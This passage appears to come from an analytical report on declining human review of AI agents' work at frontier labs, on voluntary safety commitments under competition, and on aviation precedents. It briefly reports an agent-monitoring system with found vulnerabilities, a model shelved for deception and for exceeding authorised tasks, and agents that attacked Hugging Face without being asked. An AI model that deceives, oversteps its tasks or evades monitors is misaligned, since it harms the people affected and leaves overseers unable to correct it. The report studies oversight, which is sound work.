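All of those bugs had already passed the checks of the time, including any human review. The test is therefore good evidence that Claude adds something to human review, but it cannot show whether Claude could replace it. Suppose human reviewers caught 80 of 100 faults, and the 20 they missed later caused incidents. Anthropic's test covers only faults like those 20. Claude would have caught about seven of them, so people and Claude together would let 13 through. The number Claude alone would let through also depends on how many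 of the other 80 it can find. If it finds 90% of them, it lets through 21 faults in total, about as many as people did. If it finds half, it lets through 53.

Claude's record on website incidents may be a poor guide to how it would do on experiments. A website outage is obvious, but a faulty research result can look like a success, as when a team tunes a training recipe on the questions later used to test it.

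Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption by organisations, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Cherny as placing Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, agents' work goes through automatic reviews, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run while people steer by intent. Neither step includes a check that anyone understands what the agents built. Cherny's description fits the code figures, since an automatic reviewer now reads the changes that a person once read.

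Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The developer did not say how often this happens.

### Monitoring for misbehaviour

Companies also count how often they check agents for misbehaviour, such as evading a restriction or using data without permission. IT之家 describes two automated systems that Anthropic uses for these checks. One examines each action before the agent takes it. In August 2026 it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. The other scans transcripts of finished work. It produces the roughly 100,000 flags a week mentioned earlier, and people read the 50 or so that rank highest.

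One or two of every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies that Anthropic's agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 OpenAI coding sessions went to further review.

Pistillo and colleagues sum up these counts by writing that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. They acknowledge that the public data on review is mostly about monitoring, so the figure doesn't measure how much research people check. A researcher who spends a morning going through an agent's experiment adds nothing to the count of 50. An agent that tunes a recipe on its own test questions may not set off an alarm, because it has not tried to evade anyone. The company could raise the 50 to 5,000 and still have nobody who understood why a training recipe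 worked. Neither developer has published a comparable count for research quality, such as the share of experiments that a person reran or the number of scale-ups that a reviewer rejected.

The monitoring counts do show that AI now selects what people review. Anthropic's staff see a transcript only if one automated system flags it and others rank it near the top, so a fault in those systems could keep people from seeing transcripts that need review. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

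### Comments on open-source code

Code review in open-source projects is public, so Bodkin and colleagues measured it in leading AI projects from 224 organisations, using data up to June 2026. People consistently reviewed around 80% of the changes in which the researchers detected no AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to between 36% and 46% of their early-2024 level. Accounts that submit code from fleets of agents received far fewer comments still.

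A steady 80% means that people kept up the formal step. Comments are a trace of actual reading, though an imperfect one, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may approve a change without a word. The drop in comments could mean that reviewers pay less attention, or that the code has fewer faults to comment on. Suppose a thousand lines used to contain 12.5 faults and reviewers noticed 80% of them, leaving ten comments. Either change alone could bring the comments down to four:

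| | Early 2024 | Better code | Less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per thousand lines | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Share that reviewers notice | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Faults that get through | 2.5 | 1 | 8.5 |

The last two columns have the same comment count, but more than eight times as many faults get through in the last one. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the faults that turn up later. Chan and colleagues propose that developers do this regularly, recording how serious each fault was, how long it took to find and whether people or AI had reviewed the code. Bodkin and colleagues object that the results arrive only after the damage is done.

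Better code could explain the whole drop only if code contained about 60% fewer faults than it did when people wrote nearly all of it. The opinions of Anthropic's staff make this doubtful. They don't fully agree, but many thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. Anthropic's code differs from that of open-source projects, and its staff may have higher standards, but nothing in their account suggests that faults fell suddenly by enough to leave reviewers with so little to say.

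Comments per line could also fall without reviewers paying less attention or the code getting better. If agents write two and a half times as many lines to do the same job, comments per line fall by 60% even if reviewers make the same remarks about each feature. Automated reviewers may also deal with simple problems first, and programmers may discuss a design with an agent before they submit it. Reduced attention is probably part of the explanation, because the volume of code has grown faster than the supply of reviewers, but the data cannot show how large a part.

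Open-source projects differ from frontier developers in ways that could shift the result in either direction. Their maintainers often review code from strangers, which gives them reason to be careful, but many are short of time. A frontier developer can pay for more reviewers, but it also has more agents, and Anthropic's output per engineer has grown a great deal.

### What researchers say

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that all technical work had sped up fourfold. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold increase in code implied that coding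 agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. Kwa noted that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

METR has reasons to be cautious about such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reported a survey in which people estimated that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also found that an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The staff may still have been closer to the truth than some outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate of the overall pace.

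Polls about output give only indirect evidence about review. Someone who produces four times as much in the same hours has a quarter of the time for each piece of work, including checking it.

One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described good days, when everything works and personal effort seems pointless, and bad days, when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". When things break, a company needs someone who can work out what happened. This employee describes losing track of their own work, much as the airline pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were.

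A third employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster and nobody owes it a favour afterwards. But a colleague who helped with a script also read it, and might have asked what it was for. If requests like this disappear, a company loses informal review that was never part of any policy. Anthropic picked these remarks from internal discussions, so they show that some employees have had such experiences but can't be used to estimate how many.

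Two OpenAI researchers have gone further in public statements that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to make the work that models do for them truly their own, and that they increasingly depend on the models even to perceive the world. Selsam barely looks at raw code any more. A researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one AI model to read another's output, and that people still read the code about one model generation earlier. If this is typical, close reading of code disappeared at OpenAI within about a year. But these are two people, and researchers who still read everything have less reason to post about it.

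Some researchers think it is sensible to review less. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training setup of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. The agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy concluded that researchers trust their own intuition too much and should take themselves out of the loop wherever success can be measured objectively. He thinks the models are worse where it can't.

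Karpathy's example is a small, quick experiment with a score at the end. Requiring human approval slows this kind of work most, and automatic checks work best on it. His advice applies less well to a decision about a month-long run, and it depends on the score measuring what the researcher wants. Selsam's worry and Karpathy's advice are compatible if companies drop human review only for work that a score can evaluate. But agents are increasingly doing work that a score can't evaluate, and nobody has shown that researchers who stop reading code for scored work will keep reading it for the rest.

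Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2026, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of the field, the share of all researchers who hold this view could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Many of those interviewed also doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line. One argued that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. A rule that a person must approve every scale-up has this weakness, since someone could satisfy it by signing a summary they hadn't read.

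### What people still decide

People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose research directions and make the main go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for safety frameworks, and safety and security committees as the people who make go/no-go decisions. These include whether to approve an expensive training run, release a model, or reduce the oversight of agents.

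Anthropic has tested how well Claude chooses research directions. It collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a wrong turn. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The model's step was judged better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

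Those were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share *w* of all decisions were of the first kind, the model would win more than half overall only if

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) > 0.5

which means *w* above 68%. Researchers would have to be going astray in more than two thirds of their decisions, so in April people were probably still the better judges of where to go next. The test also gives a reason to have researchers choose first and then hear the model's view, as Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest, since the model helps most when the researcher is about to make a mistake. The difficulty is knowing which cases those are.

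The models and their share of the work have both grown since April. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation ratings and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps approach full automation by the end of that year. The forecast rests on a trend of less than a year, measured by Claude, so it is weak evidence of when, or whether, a company will hand over decisions that it deliberately keeps for senior staff.

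Faster work puts pressure on those decisions even if people keep making them. Anthropic writes that its staff now generate far more ideas, projects and tools than the company can pursue. If the number of candidates grows faster than the number of experienced people choosing among them, each gets less thought.

Agents also process the evidence that senior staff use to make decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents now create data and test environments for evaluating new models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. An executive deciding whether to release a model may therefore be reading a second model's summary of how it did on tests written by a third. In the cooperative trial, the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through four earlier choices of method. An executive who still makes the final decision can lose influence over it in the same way.

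## Voluntary commitments by AI companies under competition

People at frontier developers still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, but hardly any company has promised to keep it that way. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which important decisions companies would leave to humans no matter how capable their agents became. Anthropic has come closest to a promise. In a November 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing, it wrote that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which decisions.

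The closest evidence on whether companies would keep human review under competition is how they have treated their wider safety commitments, such as promises to pause training, withhold models or admit outside evaluators. Like human review, these commitments slow down the company that makes them but protect many people outside it. Most are also larger and easier for outsiders to see than a researcher's review of a training recipe, so a company could keep its public promises and still let that review lapse.

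### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain an unusually strict promise not to train any new model until the company could guarantee that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. The company called the change a pragmatic response to a new political and competitive landscape and denied that it had given in to market pressure.

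Anthropic now promises to be transparent and to match its rivals' safety efforts. It would hold back development only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk was serious. Matching rivals requires no more than the rivals do, so if every other developer let agents approve their own training runs, Anthropic could do the same without breaking its promise. The condition about leading can also fail in a close race, because each company may honestly believe that another is ahead, and then none of them stops.

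In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Kaplan's argument is that a pause by one company puts it at a large competitive disadvantage (a very high *r*) and prevents little harm (a low *H*), because a rival would build the dangerous system anyway. Both points are reasonable for a pause with no end date, but they apply much less to a ten-hour review before a month-long run, which delays the run by 1.4% and catches faults in the company's own model whatever its rivals do. The February change is weak evidence that companies would drop small human checks. It is better evidence of how easily companies can drop promises in general, because Anthropic removed an absolute rule by its own decision and the main penalty was criticism.

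In April 2025, OpenAI made its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, similarly dependent on what rivals do. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. One argument for such a clause is that safeguards on one model protect the public less once an equally dangerous model without them is on the market.

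Conditional promises can help companies cooperate. In the repeated version of the two-company game, each company keeps its gates because it expects the other to retaliate otherwise. This can work for model releases because they are public. A company that applied OpenAI's reasoning to its rivals' internal approval steps would have to rely on rumours, since it can't observe those steps directly.

The clause also lets one company's lapse weaken safety requirements at the others. Suppose five companies have made promises like this one, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards in a given year. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the others may then loosen their requirements. Even if each stays slightly stricter than the last company to loosen, as OpenAI promises to, the whole group could end up with much weaker requirements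 than it started with.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together, but did not ask their own employers to slow down first.

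### Delays that companies accepted

Companies have nevertheless given up some speed since then. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

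This is the clearest recent case of a human decision still affecting a release, because people stopped one that would otherwise have gone ahead. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop it. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. A second public failure within months could have hurt OpenAI far more than postponing the release.

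Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining (the long initial run that produces a new base model) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the two main reasons were to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

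Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that train and run its frontier models to alignment and other safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

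In November, Anthropic voluntarily held back a training run until its safeguards improved, which is roughly what its old rule would have required. A rule matters most when the people in charge would rather not follow it, and by November Anthropic's leaders wanted to slow down.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice for Anthropic. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Records of how Anthropic uses its chips could show whether Archimedes was right, but no outsider has published any.

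Amodei's essay also contained a smaller commitment. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule, which Anthropic calls an experiment, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better AI models. The research resumes after 14 days whether or not anyone has decided that it should.

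### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project added these delays to their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the forecasters consider a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when the run starts it can use better methods than it would have used in November.

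Anthropic's 14-day wait would have a larger effect only if the company kept it throughout the period of rapid acceleration. In that case, the same model predicts that the wait would delay full automation of AI R&D by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days.

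Their explanation is that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a new model would make research *b* times as fast as its predecessor does. During a wait of *w* days, researchers using the old model do as much work as the new one would have supported in *w*/*b* days, so the wait costs

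delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*b*)

If a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, waiting 14 days to use it delays research by 2.3 days. The delay is 4.7 days if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 7 days if it doubles the speed. Over six generations of models, each making research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the delays add up to 28 days.

Häggström (2026), a critic of Anthropic, reaches a higher figure of 84 days (6 × 14) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* by generously assuming that no progress happens during the waits, and still considers the offer inadequate. The gain is small by Amodei's own standard. He wrote in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and a delay of 37 days is about a tenth of one year.

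Amodei proposes that the law require every frontier company to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Lifland is less critical. The AI Futures Project wants a much greater slowdown, but considers the 14-day wait worthwhile, partly because it lets a company practise the technique.

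The forecasts estimate only how long the delays postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model's weights, the benefit could be large even if those capabilities arrive only three days later. The forecasts are also relevant to what Anthropic gives up by delaying. If the delay barely slows its progress, Anthropic has probably given up much less of its competitive position than "very substantial" implies.

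The quickest human steps would fit within the fourteen-day wait. Fourteen days is 336 hours, enough for 33 ten-hour reviews one after another, or for a round of comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 17 audits take about 770 hours of auditors' time, which ten auditors working eight hours a day would finish in ten working days. Anthropic could therefore audit its researchers' understanding of a new model before agents used that model for further capabilities research, without lengthening the wait.

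### Can a good example pull rivals along?

Amodei's case for acting alone rests on what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts recruits, and competitors adopt it to avoid losing people. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

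This is in tension with Kaplan's reason for removing the pause commitment, because if rivals follow a good example, stopping alone could help. The two positions are compatible if companies copy an example only when doing so requires little sacrifice. A company will copy a practice that wins recruits and uses a little computing power, but it won't copy a halt to training, because no number of recruits would make up for it. Amodei himself writes that commercial competition drives a very real race to the bottom and that the race to the top counteracts it.

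The evidence for Anthropic's influence on its rivals is an account by its own chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz worries that job candidates may praise a practice because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, which would give rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about it. Mowshowitz also objects that a company racing to the top speeds up its rivals' race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field.

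Competition for researchers could spread human steps in research more easily than customer demand could. Customers cannot see where a developer requires human approval, but a researcher with a job offer can ask future colleagues whether anyone still reads the code and what happens when a reviewer says no. Researchers who dislike losing track of their own work might prefer a company where they regularly do some of it by hand. Others would choose the company with the most agents and the fewest approvals. Nobody has published evidence of which preference is more common, and Amodei does not name the practices that other companies copied.

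### Letting outsiders check

A company is more likely to believe a rival's promise, and to keep its own, if someone independent can confirm that the rival is keeping it. In the September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. His two reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was beginning to improve AI. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

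Such evaluators could learn a lot about human review by counting how many training runs reviewers reject, attending an approval meeting, or running a seeded-flaw test without telling the reviewers when. Companies have done little of this themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the human review step in its monitoring, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

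METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which began before Amodei made the promise, show some of what can go wrong. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could share its broadest conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that outsiders must therefore take more of its conclusions on trust than they should have to.

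Competition thus weakens outside checks as well as the promises themselves, because evidence about how fast a company is moving can also help its rivals move faster. Evidence about human review is less sensitive. Knowing how many planted faults Anthropic's reviewers had caught would do little to help a rival train a better model. A company would therefore find it harder to justify withholding such a figure on competitive grounds, although it might still fear embarrassment.

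Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Such a check could also help show whether a pretraining delay had shifted resources towards safety. Pistillo and colleagues cite the dropped check and the redactions as reasons to doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

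Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the company they examine. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. So far, METR has not lost access because of its criticism. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, and three months later Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of catastrophic risks for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

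METR's access to Anthropic's private report let it compare that report with what Anthropic published. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

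A company that ties its safeguards to thresholds has a reason to report values just below them, such as 1.97 instead of 2, even though the difference is tiny. Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and the company said in its November filing that it might soon meet it. A rule that a person must approve certain decisions above some level of automation would have the same weakness if the company measured that level itself.

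The White House Accord of September 2026 extends outside checking to more of the industry. According to Amodei, it also advocates steps similar to embedding evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

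The standards could require human approval at certain steps. Accounting controls can require a second person to approve a large payment, and a similar rule could require a person to approve a large training run. Because several rivals would adopt the same standards, each would fall behind less than if it acted alone. But the Accord is voluntary, and an auditor who checked only for signatures would pass a company whose reviewers approved everything. Its value for human judgment depends on whether the standards require companies to test their reviewers. Companies that also wanted to agree on a common speed would have to consider antitrust law.

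### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of AI's role and denied that AI-written code had caused the outages.

If the report is right, Amazon added a human approval step under heavy competitive pressure, without any law requiring it. The step was also in its interest. An online shop loses sales as soon as it goes down, so Amazon bears much of the harm itself and finds out about it within minutes. If Amazon is right about the cause, the case is weaker evidence about AI, though outages may still make a company more cautious about approving changes.

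A developer that drops review of its research gets no such signal, because a faulty result can look like a success for months. Senior engineers can also start approving code without reading it carefully if the amount of code grows faster than their number. The Financial Times reported the sign-off requirement but did not establish how carefully the senior engineers read the code.

### What the surviving promises share

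The promises that have lasted so far tend to have a limited cost, and most are visible or followed a recent incident.

| Commitment | Cost to the company | What outsiders can see | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no training without guaranteed safeguards | A halt with no end date | The published policy | Removed in February |
| OpenAI: safeguards whatever rivals release | Sales lost to a less careful rival | Its releases and announcements | Conditional since April 2025 |
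| OpenAI: no release of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | Whether the model goes on sale | Kept; a later model came out in November |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Little beyond the company's word | Under way |
| Anthropic: wait before capabilities research | 14 days per model | Little, because the research is internal | Announced as an experiment |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | What the evaluators may publish | Begun |
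| The Accord: safety teams and auditors | Staff time and fees | Whether each company meets the deadlines | Due December 31 |

A limit on how much a commitment can set a company back seems to matter most. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, it knew roughly how much the delay would set it back, and it could stop its 14-day experiment after one model. Under the old rule, it could not have known how long a pause would last or how far its rivals would get in the meantime. Human gates before large runs also have this advantage, since a company can estimate how many hours they will take. Reading everything that agents write has no such limit, because the time it takes rises with the agents' output.

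A public delay may also impress recruits, customers and politicians, which makes up for some of what the company loses by waiting. Nolan notes that Anthropic called in June for a pause that would apply to its rivals too, a week after filing confidentially to go public, and that some observers suspected an attempt to build excitement. Whatever the company's motive, if restraint improves a company's reputation, companies will prefer the kinds that make headlines, and a researcher sending back a training recipe does not. The 14-day wait shares some of this problem, since Anthropic gets credit for announcing it while outsiders cannot easily check that it happens.

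The role of incidents is less certain. Anthropic removed its pause commitment five months before the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all the new restraint came after the attack. Amodei cited the attack as a reason for slowing down in September, but said that no incident prompted the November delay. If companies are careful because they fear another attack, they may become less careful as the memory of this one fades.

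Other explanations fit the same dates. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and its own staff were asking governments for ways to slow down. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that American companies have become less worried about Chinese rivals, who are finding it harder to copy their models. In that case, the companies would have slowed down because they felt less pressure, which would be little evidence of how they would behave under more pressure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

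There are too few cases to choose between these explanations. Nearly all come from two companies, and three of Anthropic's commitments appeared in essays by its chief executive within three months, so they may reflect one decision to change course. Companies also announce promises more readily than they admit that steps have lapsed, so a count of public cases will make voluntary restraint look more reliable than it is.

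The commitments are also too new to have faced much competitive pressure. No rival has pulled clearly ahead of Anthropic during its delay, and the company does not have to decide whether to extend the delay until January, when the Accord's standards for internal controls are also due.

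## How human judgment steps fared in other competitive fields

AI companies' safety commitments are at most a few years old, but airlines, aircraft makers and nuclear plants have kept, weakened or dropped costly human steps for decades. Breast screening and theoretical computer science add two recent cases in which AI prompted the change. These five cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often human steps survive. Crashes and new laws leave long public records, but there is no such record when a company quietly drops a review and has no accident. The available records do show what each step cost, who paid for it, and what kept it in place or removed it.

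### Hand-flying in automated cockpits

Senior officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. Automation saves fuel, reduces the pilots' workload and lets aircraft fly closer together. Flying by hand on a routine flight is deliberate practice, and the airline gives up a little efficiency each time. The practice mostly benefits passengers, on the rare flight when the automation fails.

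In its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying in daily operations and in training. EASA (2013), the European regulator, made a similar recommendation. Neither was binding. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that two of nine airlines, picked at random from 81, discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. One of the two allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

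Nine airlines are a small sample, so the true share of airlines that discouraged hand-flying could have been anywhere from a few per cent to more than half. The FAA did not know the share either, and it had never checked whether hand-flying had increased after its advice. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

Pilots' own accounts of how much they flew by hand were not a reliable guide to their skill. The auditors cite a 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation in which 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, the 30 pilots averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. Official tests could miss this weakness because they allowed automation. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot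 as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the chance of an error. An AI company would have the same problem if it tested its researchers' judgment while they had agents to help.

Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The FAA (2022) advises airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and to leave the decision to the captain's judgment. This is reasonable, but it leaves inspectors with no number to check.

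The law did more for a narrower skill, stall recovery. In February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. Congress then told the FAA to require training in recognising and recovering from stalls. The FAA issued its rule in 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The rule also requires airlines to train and test pilots on arrivals and departures flown by hand. Airlines pay for the simulator sessions, but none gains an advantage by skipping them, because all US airlines must provide them.

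The 2013 rule is weaker on attention. Pilots now mostly monitor the automation, and US accident investigators concluded that the Colgan crew's monitoring errors showed a need for specific training in monitoring. The rule requires airlines to include monitoring in their training but not to evaluate how well pilots do it. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for call-outs, the phrases a pilot says on noticing a change. A pilot can make a call-out without understanding what the change means. The auditors asked the FAA to develop measures of monitoring. The agency promised guidance on pilots' duties but refused to base training on such measures.

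### Boeing's delegated reviewers

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets an aircraft manufacturer's employees do part of its safety review and approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA needs fewer staff as a result, and the manufacturer spends less time waiting. But these reviewers may have to delay their own employer's schedule.

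Boeing developed the 737 MAX while competing with Airbus for sales of single-aisle airliners. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, pressure to keep production on schedule, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also found that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS, a flight-control system, without fully understanding it. The approval steps were formally in place but did not stop a dangerous design. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the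 committee took as proof that the regulations themselves needed repair.

The report also contains evidence of pressure on the reviewers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing reviewers who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the recommendations of the agency's own inspectors, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. According to a separate House Transportation Committee statement (2020), the FAA opened two investigations into possible violations in Boeing's delegation programme, which Bloomberg linked to undue pressure.

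Many reviewers probably doubted they could safely say no. The survey was Boeing's own, and although the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, they drew on about 600,000 pages of records. But perceived pressure does not show that any particular reviewer approved something unsafe.

Boeing had strong reasons of its own to avoid the crashes, since regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide and the company lost billions of dollars. In the earlier arithmetic, Boeing bore a large share *s* of the harm, yet the review failed, apparently because managers underestimated the expected harm *H*. Self-interest leads a company to protect a review only if its managers believe the review prevents serious harm.

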